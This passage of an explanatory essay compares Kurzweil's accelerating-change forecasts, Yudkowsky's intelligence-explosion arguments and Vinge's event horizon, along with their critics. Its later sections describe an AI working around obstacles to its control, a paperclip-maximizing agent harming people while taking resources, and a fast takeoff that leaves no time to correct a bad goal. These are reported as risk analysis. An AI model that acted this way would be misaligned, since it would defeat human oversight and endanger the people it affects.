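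His formula reaches 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 near the end of 2022 and 2 × 10^16 less than a year later, so he gives 2023 in both texts. It reaches 10^19 in 2031, so even if he had underestimated the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold, his date would move by less than nine years.

The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. If speed per dollar had doubled only every two years from 2000, $1,000 would not buy 10^16 calculations per second until about 2044. Kurzweil also assumes that from 2000 computers will mostly do a cheaper kind of calculation, suited to neural networks. He estimates that this brings the dates forward by about six years.

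Kurzweil says that a mind needs software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out what each region does and programming a computer to do the same. By 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He expected models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince human judges in conversation that it is a person. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he has a $20,000 bet on this date with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

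Kurzweil places the singularity sixteen years later, around 2045. He told More that a machine passing the test would be a milestone, but it wouldn't immediately change human identity deeply enough to cause a rupture in history. That would require biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain science and computing all to mature.

Kurzweil gets the year of the singularity from another calculation about computing, which AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expects the world to be spending $10^12 a year on computing by then, so each year's purchases would add 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10^26. A year's purchases would then add a billion times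 the capacity of all human brains, so he dates the singularity to that time.

The curves give no reason to choose a billion as the threshold. A threshold of a thousand or a trillion would give a different year, so AI Impacts describes the threshold as a guess. The inputs are also slightly inconsistent, because the appendix to the same book gives around 2049 as the date when $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.

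### Why a merger?

In Kurzweil's account, the singularity completes a merger of people with their technology. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They would first map the brain from inside, then create virtual reality by replacing the signals from the senses, and finally add thinking capacity.

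Such a mixture wouldn't stay balanced under the law of accelerating returns, because biological intelligence has a practically fixed capacity while the artificial part would at least double every year. If the artificial part began at a thousandth of the biological part, it would catch up in ten years and be a thousand times larger after twenty. Most of a person's thinking would then be nonbiological, even though no single step had replaced the person. Kurzweil can therefore claim that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

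Kurzweil himself sees a difficulty in this. If someone scans his brain, builds a copy and destroys the original, he thinks the copy is somebody else and he is dead. Replacing his neurons a few at a time ends with exactly the same machine, so perhaps that kills him too, even though his friends would notice nothing at any stage. But the body constantly replaces its own particles, and people survive that. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle open in the 2001 essay, but the merger depends on the answer, because people must survive the process to merge with machines.

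The curves don't settle the matter either. Cheaper computing makes stronger stand-alone AI possible as well as stronger brain implants, and stand-alone AI needs no surgery or nanobots. More describes an outcome, which he associates with Moravec, where such AI systems leave humans behind and people have no guaranteed place. Kurzweil expects something better because he thinks designers will derive the new minds from human ones. That depends on how people build AI, which no price curve can determine.

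### Who picks the milestones?

To show that the acceleration is older than computing, Kurzweil took major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Two billion years passed between the first life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the Web. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

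A different choice of events might give a different line. Kurzweil responded by adding fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more but followed the same trend. He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had made by grouping similar events from different lists.

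This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but the lists could share a bias. Their makers all know recent history best, so they may well divide the last few centuries more finely than the last few hundred million years. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own. And a straight line on this kind of chart isn't strictly exponential growth, because it means that the gaps between events shrink along with the time left before the present and would reach zero at the date when someone drew the chart.

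Modis became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalls that he once believed he had discovered the subject himself, and then found what he calls a cult growing around it. He considers Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the singularity but accuses Kurzweil of "para-science". He complains that singularity writers don't define their terms precisely, check their data carefully or estimate their uncertainties.

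Modis also read the milestones differently. In 2002 he forecast that the rate of change would soon stop accelerating and then slow down, as it does in the second half of an S-curve. Twenty years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he compared that forecast with an exponential trend. If the trend were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

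The test would be stronger if someone other than Modis had judged it. Whether the smartphone or deep learning belongs beside the steam engine is a matter of opinion, and people usually form that opinion long after the event. But his result shows that the same milestones support two opposite forecasts, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential curve near its middle.

Other critics accuse Kurzweil of choosing convenient technologies. In a LessWrong discussion, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one reader asked for examples of technologies that break his law, and another named transport, where decades of rapid progress gave way to stagnation. Kurzweil had already agreed in the 2005 book that transport had reached the top of an S-curve, and explained that communication now meets many of the needs that travel once did. He expected nanotechnology to later turn transport and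 energy into information technologies that improve every year. The point about communication is reasonable, but in making it Kurzweil concedes that progress in a technology can flatten without a successor of its own kind. And if every exception is treated as a technology that hasn't yet become an information technology, no exception can count against the law.

### Could the curve meet a brake?

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked a different step. They doubted that software would keep pace with hardware, because understanding a natural system gets harder as researchers go deeper. Each discovery about the brain reveals further detail and calls for more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so the remaining work grows even as faster computers help. Allen and Greaves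 called this growing difficulty the complexity brake.

Kurzweil's model assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which critics deny. If each new piece of knowledge takes more computing than the last, the same growth in computing power produces slower growth in knowledge. Depending on how steeply the difficulty rises, knowledge could still grow exponentially at a lower rate, or grow much more slowly than exponentially.

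Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. Allen and Greaves had objected that his law isn't a physical law, and he answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe regular behaviour that emerges from many unpredictable events. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they feared, because it has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. Since the brain has trillions of connections, he concluded that most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns.

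The genome argument limits how much separate design the brain can contain, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to understand, since a very short computer program can produce behaviour that nobody can analyse. The brake, however, applies to reverse engineering the brain, a route that AI developers turned out not to need. They trained the large language models of the 2020s on text, without a finished map of the brain. Kurzweil had allowed for this when he told More that reverse engineering was one workable path to human-level AI, but not the only one.

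More himself thought that the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones. Inventions such as electricity and the telephone had taken decades to change daily life, and he had watched companies struggle to reorganize themselves around new software. He placed the singularity between 2020 and 2100, most likely around the middle of the century. Kurzweil answered that new technologies now spread faster too, and that progress flows around resistance like a stream around stones. He said that some farmers still plough with oxen, but that this doesn't slow down chip design at Intel.

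That is a good answer about chips, but Kurzweil defines the singularity as a transformation of human life, which requires people to adopt the technology as well as invent it. A price curve can't show when most people will agree to have machines in their brains.

### The 2024 book

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and he still expected humans to merge with machines. He now writes that nanobots will connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that this will have expanded human intelligence millions of times by 2045.

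Kurzweil's account of how human-level AI will be reached changed most. In 2005 he expected it to come mainly from brain scans and models of brain regions. In 2024 he gives much of that role to deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, and treats language models as evidence that 2029 is realistic. He also describes the law of accelerating returns mainly as a property of information technologies, whereas in 2001 he had applied it to "all of technology". This narrower claim makes the slow progress of transport less of a problem for him, but it also weakens the support that the long chart of milestones gave to his dates.

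He also gives more space to jobs and to the dangers of the new technologies. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, still finds the book too idealistic, with too little on the ethical and social problems such changes would bring.

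## Why did Yudkowsky expect a sudden explosion of intelligence?

Yudkowsky took the intelligence explosion from Good and spent years trying to work out how fast it would go. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into one paragraph, which has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
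- Premise 2: Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- Conclusion: Such a machine could design better machines, so an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers supplies a step that Good left out. A machine may be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one more intelligent than itself. But if people designed it, they were able to design a machine that intelligent, so a better designer should be able to design a more intelligent one. That machine can then do the same.

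Even this doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, yet none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument is missing an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

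*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's idea to a 1959 text. In another early version, Good (1962) proposes starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He says engineers could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with the potential of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

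### Infinity in four years

At seventeen, Yudkowsky was asking people what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. He answered in 1996 with an argument that Chalmers later made known to philosophers. Suppose AI researchers start at human speed, and every doubling of computing speed takes them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, and the whole series adds up to four years.

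The argument dates from 1996, because Hanson quoted it that November on the Extropians' mailing list, though a reader in the LessWrong thread *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the essay older than an update from 2000. In the quoted message, Yudkowsky adds that a "recursive Moore's Law" is enough to outrun any task, without greater smartness. Hanson answered that computer power isn't smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why power should double every two *subjective* years. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, denied that computer power was still doubling every two years even by the calendar.

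Hanson's point about subjective years is the more damaging one, because the sum depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much thought as the last, the calendar times are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. If each takes twice as much thought, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is merely exponential. If the work grows faster still, progress slows down.

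In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil in 2001 why his chart of Moore's law showed the usual pace continuing even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that better chips would become harder to design at the same rate as their designers became more intelligent. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. Human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, had produced the existing curve, so he expected faster engineers to produce a faster one.

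The 1996 sum also assumes that only thinking takes time. If each new generation of chips needs six months of factory work that no amount of thought can shorten, the doubling time can never fall below six months, and computing speed never reaches infinity.

Physics rules out infinity, since a finite supply of energy can't power unlimited computing, but Yudkowsky's estimates suggest that this limit is a long way off. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain also gives off about a million times more heat than the theoretical minimum. He concludes that minds could think at least a million times faster than people do, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, which the 1996 sum completes about two minutes before the end of its fourth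 year, so the explosion would be almost as sudden even with physical limits.

### A bottleneck, then a snap

The sum covers only speed, and Vinge called fast human-like minds "weak superhumanity". Yudkowsky turned to the quality of thinking in 1998, when More told Vinge he expected human-level AI but doubted it would immediately lead to anything far more intelligent.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answers More with three linked quantities. Power is the computing hardware an AI has, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from that hardware, and intelligence lets it improve its own code, which raises its efficiency. Power stays fixed in the short term, so the outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence raises efficiency. The AI stops improving if the gains shrink quickly, but if each gain brings another at least as large, it has passed what he called the Transcend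 Point.

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to get stuck below the human level, before they understood their own architecture. Until an AI understood its overall design, it could only tune the parts it already had. After that, it could give itself new abilities. His precedent was EURISKO, an early AI program that could not program itself for new domains.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with every human ability would be more than human-level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind. When Kasparov wondered how to place a queen, Deep Blue would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. Similarly, an AI that wrote software might perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes.

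Yudkowsky admitted that More's position had some support, since nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence and perhaps every mind gets stuck there. He replied that people don't wire their own brains. Genes and a simple growth process do that, so the human level may only be where that process stops. This removes one reason to expect a barrier at the human level, but it doesn't show that no barrier exists.

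Yudkowsky's best guess was a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". With an unlucky balance of hardware and efficiency, an AI might stay at the human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. He said several times that More could be right.

### What the multiplication factor measures

The Transcend Point is a critical threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's later chain-reaction analogy. In his 2007 essay, he put that threshold at an average of just above one (">1.000") further improvement for each improvement.

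Physicists call this average the multiplication factor, k. Small differences in k matter a great deal when it is close to one. At 0.98, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) = 50 improvements, counting itself, while at 1.02 the number of improvements per round doubles every 35 rounds. Someone who watched only the first few rounds could hardly tell the two cases apart.

The factor, k, doesn't measure how long a round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this in his 2013 paper with the first man-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k was below one. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, those released immediately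 by fission, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

An AI can make prompt improvements at once, by rewriting its code or renting more computers. Delayed improvements come from building new chip factories. An AI that needed new factories to keep k above one would grow at a pace people could follow, but it might grow too fast for them if rewriting its code were enough. Short rounds of improvement matter so much because gains compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by a factor of 1.001 in an hour. If the returns are reinvested every hour, the second grows more than six-thousandfold in a year.

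Engineers already use computers to design better computers, but Yudkowsky thinks this feedback loop is weak because humans still do the engineering. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he asks how Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had much worse or much better computers on their desks. He guesses that doublings would take nineteen months with the worse computers and seventeen with the better ones, instead of eighteen, because computing isn't the engineers' main constraint. He argues that the loop becomes strong only when the computers do the engineering themselves.

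In 2013 Yudkowsky insisted that he was not arguing by analogy from nuclear chain reactions, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He added that AI would be harder to control, because the bricks in a nuclear pile will not push a neutron-absorbing rod back out, but an AI pursuing a goal might work around an obstacle. The chain reaction shows what an intelligence explosion would require, but the value of k for AI still had to be established from evidence.

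### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky now put the problem in economic terms. An AI can invest its thinking in faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. He described three answers to the question of how large the returns are.

| Factor k | Name | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing. | Self-improvement dies out and life continues much as before. |
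| Just above 1 | Combustion | The economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles in a month to a year. |
| Well above 1, in quick rounds | Explosion | People could never reinvest discoveries in better brains, but an AI could. | One AI gains an enormous lead in a short time. |

The fizzle follows from logarithmic returns. If an AI puts in a million units of work and gets back the base-ten logarithm of that, it has only 6 units to reinvest. Its total rises to 1,000,006, so the next return is also about 6. Combustion is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, who expected the whole economy to speed up together.

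### Evidence from brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence that an intelligence explosion wouldn't fizzle out is the evolution of human intelligence. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much effort as the last, evolution should have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't take that long. Yudkowsky calls his own version of this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

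He also argues from brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would then favor smaller brains. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, as when people spend more on lighting after it becomes more efficient.

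He then considers a mind that takes over the role of natural selection. Evolution put roughly steady pressure on hominid brains from outside, and their intelligence rose at least in proportion to the cumulative pressure. An AI that improved itself would work faster as it became more intelligent. If its intelligence is proportional to the total work done so far, and its rate of work is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. For growth to be faster than exponential, intelligence would have to rise more than proportionally with total work. Exponential growth can still be an explosion in Yudkowsky's sense if the doubling time is very short, but a machine's doubling time can't be inferred from the fossil record.

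The brain argument has other weaknesses, several of which Yudkowsky concedes. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, not intelligence, and he notes that von Neumann had only one child. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so selection for size has probably weakened. Almost all the impressive results come from one species.

A more serious objection is that humans may owe most of their advantage to a few one-time gains, such as language, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. Yudkowsky accepts that such gains exist but doubts that they all lie in the past, since people still can't copy skills directly between brains or rewrite the way they think. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the next gain would be.

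### Evidence from chips and chess

The evidence from computing is mixed. Intel spent exponentially more money and research time on each generation of chips, which looks like diminishing returns, but the chips' power grew faster than the spending. Yudkowsky sees weaker returns in science as a whole. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers join.

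Chess is the clearest case, since a program needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. In another post on its blog, Princeton CITP uses this as evidence against Good, because chess programs improved linearly for over thirty years while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. But whether these returns are poor depends on the unit. Every 400 Elo points multiply the expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds.

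Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from chess, that better software had improved play more than better hardware had. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. That rating gap gives the stronger program an expected score of about 95%.

This is also why Yudkowsky dropped the premise of his 1996 calculation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he, Shulman and colleagues suspected that AI is primarily a software problem that requires new insight. By 2013 he expected an AI to improve its algorithms and take over existing computers long before a new generation of chips arrived. He called it pointless to predict AI from Moore's law, the way Kurzweil does, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a mind needs.

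Yudkowsky defends extrapolating beyond the data by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a regular pattern may break once the behaviour behind it changes. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the central bank tried to exploit it. Yudkowsky argues that growth curves measured while humans did all the research may break in the same way. Lucas's warning is a good reason to distrust the old curve, but it doesn't show what the new one would look like. Yudkowsky concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

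Yudkowsky is also unsure what would start an explosion and how long it would last. Good began with a machine far above the human level, but Yudkowsky thinks much less would be enough. Going from takeoff to superintelligence might take years, months, days or seconds. He is confident that a self-improving mind would either stall or break through, with only a narrow range in between where it improves slowly and steadily.

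### Why greater intelligence does not bring human values

Yudkowsky and Chalmers both quote Good's sentence about the last invention without its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good was still an optimist, and he opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

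Yudkowsky treats the missing condition as the central problem. His orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal. For example, a program could predict how many paperclips each action would produce. This is a factual question, and a more intelligent program would answer it better. If the program were connected to machinery that carried out whichever action yielded the most paperclips, the result would be a very capable agent whose only goal is paperclips. It wouldn't adopt kinder goals on reflection, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

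Such an agent could harm people without hating them. Most goals are easier to reach with more matter, energy and intelligence, so agents with very different goals would all compete for the resources people live on. Yudkowsky adds that human values are too complicated to capture in a short instruction such as "make people happy".

The paperclip agent proves that dangerous minds are possible, but how likely AI developers are to build one depends on their methods. If an AI improves faster than people can react, they may have no chance to correct a bad goal, and the goals of the first AI to take off could determine everything that follows. Larger returns on self-improvement therefore increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and Yudkowsky doesn't regard a hard takeoff as bad in itself.

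In 1998, Yudkowsky separated intelligence from values less firmly. He gave a moderate probability to the idea that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals have zero value and stop acting. This would mean that enough intelligence could overturn a mind's goals. His later opposition to building superintelligence depends on rejecting that view.

### Leaps without self-improvement

In one of the triggers in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, somebody with money might use an unprecedented amount of computing power to run AI algorithms that scale tolerably well. This would need no clever rewriting of code. He gave this route little space, but it became much more important over the next few years.

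In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed that version after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. People had designed its training, and it never redesigned its own architecture. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky admits that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains. He had expected sudden gains to come from self-improvement, but ordinary engineering could evidently produce large leaps before AI systems began redesigning themselves.

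Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games and the rules determine who won each one. Protein folding is closer to Yudkowsky's own scenario, in which an AI that can predict protein structures goes on to build molecular machines and gains overwhelming power. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. It was a specialised system designed by people, and no intelligence explosion followed. Predicting protein structures therefore required much less general intelligence than his scenario implied.

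In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, give the feedback loop a smaller role. They still hold that human intelligence is far below the upper limit, that machines can think much faster than people, and that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own development. But their case for danger requires only that AI becomes far more capable than humanity by some route, while developers can neither choose nor check the goals of the systems they train. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore remove one reason to expect a sudden rise, but would leave the argument about goals unanswered.

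## Can the three visions all be true?

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Under the strong event horizon thesis, the forecaster is trying to outguess superior minds. Under the strong intelligence explosion thesis, Moore's law is much too slow, because progress will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

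In the example, Kurzweil's claim contradicts both Vinge's and Yudkowsky's. The example doesn't show that Vinge and Yudkowsky disagree with each other, or how much of each claim must be dropped to remove the contradictions.

### Do the core claims need one another?

The core claims fit together. If technology is speeding up, minds smarter than ours should arrive sooner than most people expect. If those minds then improve themselves, the future will differ even more from the past. Technology that raises intelligence, which in turn produces better technology, is a clear case of technological progress reinforcing itself.

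Yet each claim could be true without the others. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People hardly notice differences between machines far below their own level, so progress seems negligible until the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability. In this model, machines become superhuman without any acceleration or self-improvement.

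Sandberg also describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand keep adjusting to each other. Under some conditions the market becomes chaotic, and small errors in a forecaster's knowledge grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless, even with no superhuman mind involved.

The core claims make one another more likely, but one could be false and the others still true. Chalmers allows that human-level AI could take centuries to arrive, so his argument for superintelligence would still hold even if all of Kurzweil's dates were wrong.

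### Where the strong claims collide

| Pair | What they claim about the time after the first superhuman mind | What removes the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Vinge | Forecasters can date new technologies, but nobody can foresee anything. | Forecast only measurable quantities, or end the curve when superhuman minds arrive. |
| Vinge and Yudkowsky | Nobody can foresee anything, but the new minds will rapidly become superintelligent. | Give up absolute unpredictability. |
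| Kurzweil and Yudkowsky | Progress keeps to its old curve, but it also jumps to machine speed. | End the curve when superhuman minds arrive, or assume a weaker feedback loop. |

Kurzweil and Vinge contradict each other only where their claims cover the same period. Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he kept that window in a 2010 talk. He could predict its arrival without knowing what would follow. Kurzweil's forecasts go much further. In his dialogue with More, he expects one cent to buy the computing capacity of the whole human race around 2059, thirty years after machines match people. Nobody could know that under the absolute reading of the event horizon.

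On the middle reading, somebody could still predict a quantity without knowing what anyone would do with it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines ordinary humans watching a society of software minds that run faster and faster. For a while the humans could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment could not keep up. The minds would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. But the humans could still measure some coarse physical properties of the machinery. Kurzweil's price curve could therefore hold in a world he could not understand at all, though it would be much less informative than his forecasts of nanobots and merged minds.

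Hutter's example also weakens Vinge's view that a patient person could follow a human-like mind that merely ran very fast. The person would need complete records and enough time to study them, and might have neither.

Vinge and Yudkowsky conflict because the intelligence explosion is a forecast about minds smarter than the forecaster. Yudkowsky predicts that these minds will keep improving until they are superintelligent. If the absolute reading of Vinge's claim were right, Yudkowsky couldn't know this, since such a mind might stop for a reason no human could think of. On the middle reading, he can still make the forecast. An observer can foresee a chess win without foreseeing the moves, and can likewise expect these minds to keep improving because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. The conflict is logical but easy to settle, as Vinge rarely behaved as if he held the absolute reading.

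Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree about how fast the world will change. They could compromise by using the curve to predict when AI will take over research, and the feedback loop to describe what happens after that. Hutter notes that Moore's law would then in a sense predict its own breakdown, since progress would suddenly become much faster. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in 1996 when, according to Chalmers, he used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later disowned both the date and the method.

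### The quarrel of June 2002

Kurzweil wanted the curve to continue unbroken. In June 2002 he and Vinge answered questions, some of them from Yudkowsky, in an online discussion on SCIFI.COM. A few days later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised Kurzweil on a mailing list for helping people understand the singularity. Yudkowsky replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), where he accused Kurzweil of not understanding it and quoted two remarks that he found "really bizarre".

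Yudkowsky took one of them from the online discussion. By his account, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI in 2029 and then said the singularity would "not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding" before 2040. Kurzweil's prediction is a little different in the transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). He expected machines to pass the Turing test and soar past human intelligence by 2029, but added that this was not the singularity. Together with nanotechnology and other trends, he said, technology would "appear to tear the fabric of human understanding" by around the mid-2040s.

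Yudkowsky was right that there was a gap, but "not begin to" and "2040" come from his own question to Kurzweil. Kurzweil had named a time by which people would see the tear, not when it would start. Yudkowsky's post also omits Kurzweil's answer. Kurzweil repeated what he had told More, that passing the Turing test wouldn't be enough, and added that the machines still had to multiply, evolve into "true super intelligences" and combine with nanotechnology.

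Part of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. Yudkowsky dated it to the first smarter-than-human mind, and Kurzweil to the resulting change in human life. But Kurzweil still needed to explain why that change would come some fifteen years after superhuman machines.

In Yudkowsky's other example, he had asked at a recent Foresight Gathering why AI systems that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By his account, Kurzweil answered, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course." The exchange isn't in the transcript because it took place elsewhere, so the only evidence for it is an opponent's word. The answer does resemble the one from 2001 in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which was that chip design gets harder as designers get smarter, and the two effects cancel out.

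Yudkowsky concluded from these remarks that Kurzweil was using "singularity" for the ordinary progress of technology. On this reading, industry would produce superhuman AI as one more product and then carry on as before, so that $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of computing in one year and a thousand brains' worth a decade later. Yudkowsky's figures are about right, since the thousandfold gain takes eight and a half years under Kurzweil's formula. Kurzweil does expect some acceleration, because the doubling time in his formula keeps shrinking, but the yearly percentage decrease is the same after 2029 as before.

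Kurzweil had a better reply than the one Yudkowsky reports. In Kurzweil's model, computers have helped produce the curve all along, and smarter machines would keep it rising as the problems got harder. Machines a million times as powerful as a brain would also arrive gradually. By his formula, $1,000 buys about 60 brains' worth of computing in 2029 and a million brains' worth in about 2040, not long before he expected human understanding to fail.

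This explains the delay, but only for someone with $1,000 to spend. At Kurzweil's 2029 price, a million brains' worth of computing costs about $16 million, which a single laboratory could afford. Much of that hardware might only run more minds in parallel instead of making one mind faster, but if the software existed, the laboratory could still add a million tireless researchers to chip design in one year. Moore's law would then stay on course only if each new doubling became enormously harder at the same moment, and Kurzweil gives no reason why it should.

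Sandberg found another weakness in the equations in Kurzweil's model, which assume that spending on computing grows at a steady rate regardless of what people learn. If new knowledge also made the economy richer, and a richer economy spent more on computers, the same equations would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil himself told More that the difference between a wall and a surge "results from a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

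Both men thus accepted that computers help build better computers, but they disagreed about how strong this feedback loop is. Measurements of research done by machines could settle that, and neither man had any. Vinge didn't take sides in the chat, but he thought the second and third generations of superhuman technology might follow within weeks.

### Other ways to divide the singularity

Several writers have tried to sort these ideas, some of them before Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. Sandberg says that Bostrom noted the three main groups in 1998. In 2002, Max More gave Kurzweil three definitions of the singularity: a wall that blocks prediction, a runaway AI that leaves humans behind, and a surge into a posthuman era. These roughly match the event horizon, the intelligence explosion and accelerating change.

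More also worked out which of his definitions are compatible, more carefully than Yudkowsky later would. He distinguished a wall at a fixed date from a horizon that moves forward as people advance. A surge is compatible with a moving horizon. Forecasters in 2002 might be unable to describe life in 2050, while forecasters in 2045 could, because they would know more and might have better minds. Kurzweil accepted this picture, so he can agree with Vinge about what people can foresee today without accepting that there is a permanent barrier.

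Sandberg's own list has nine meanings. Besides the three main ones, it includes self-improving technology and the emergence of superintelligence, which are closely related to the intelligence explosion. The other four are a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point where growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in finite time, which hardly anyone finds plausible. He adds that a singularity can be local or global, and fast or slow. The quarrel of 2002 was mainly about speed, which the names of the three schools don't indicate.

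Sandberg also warns that historical growth data probably cannot support or refute either the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. Even if the data fit Kurzweil's curves perfectly, they would therefore be little evidence for the other two visions.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, which combines Kurzweil's accelerating change with Vinge's unpredictability. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses the word only in a core sense, to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not machines also get faster.

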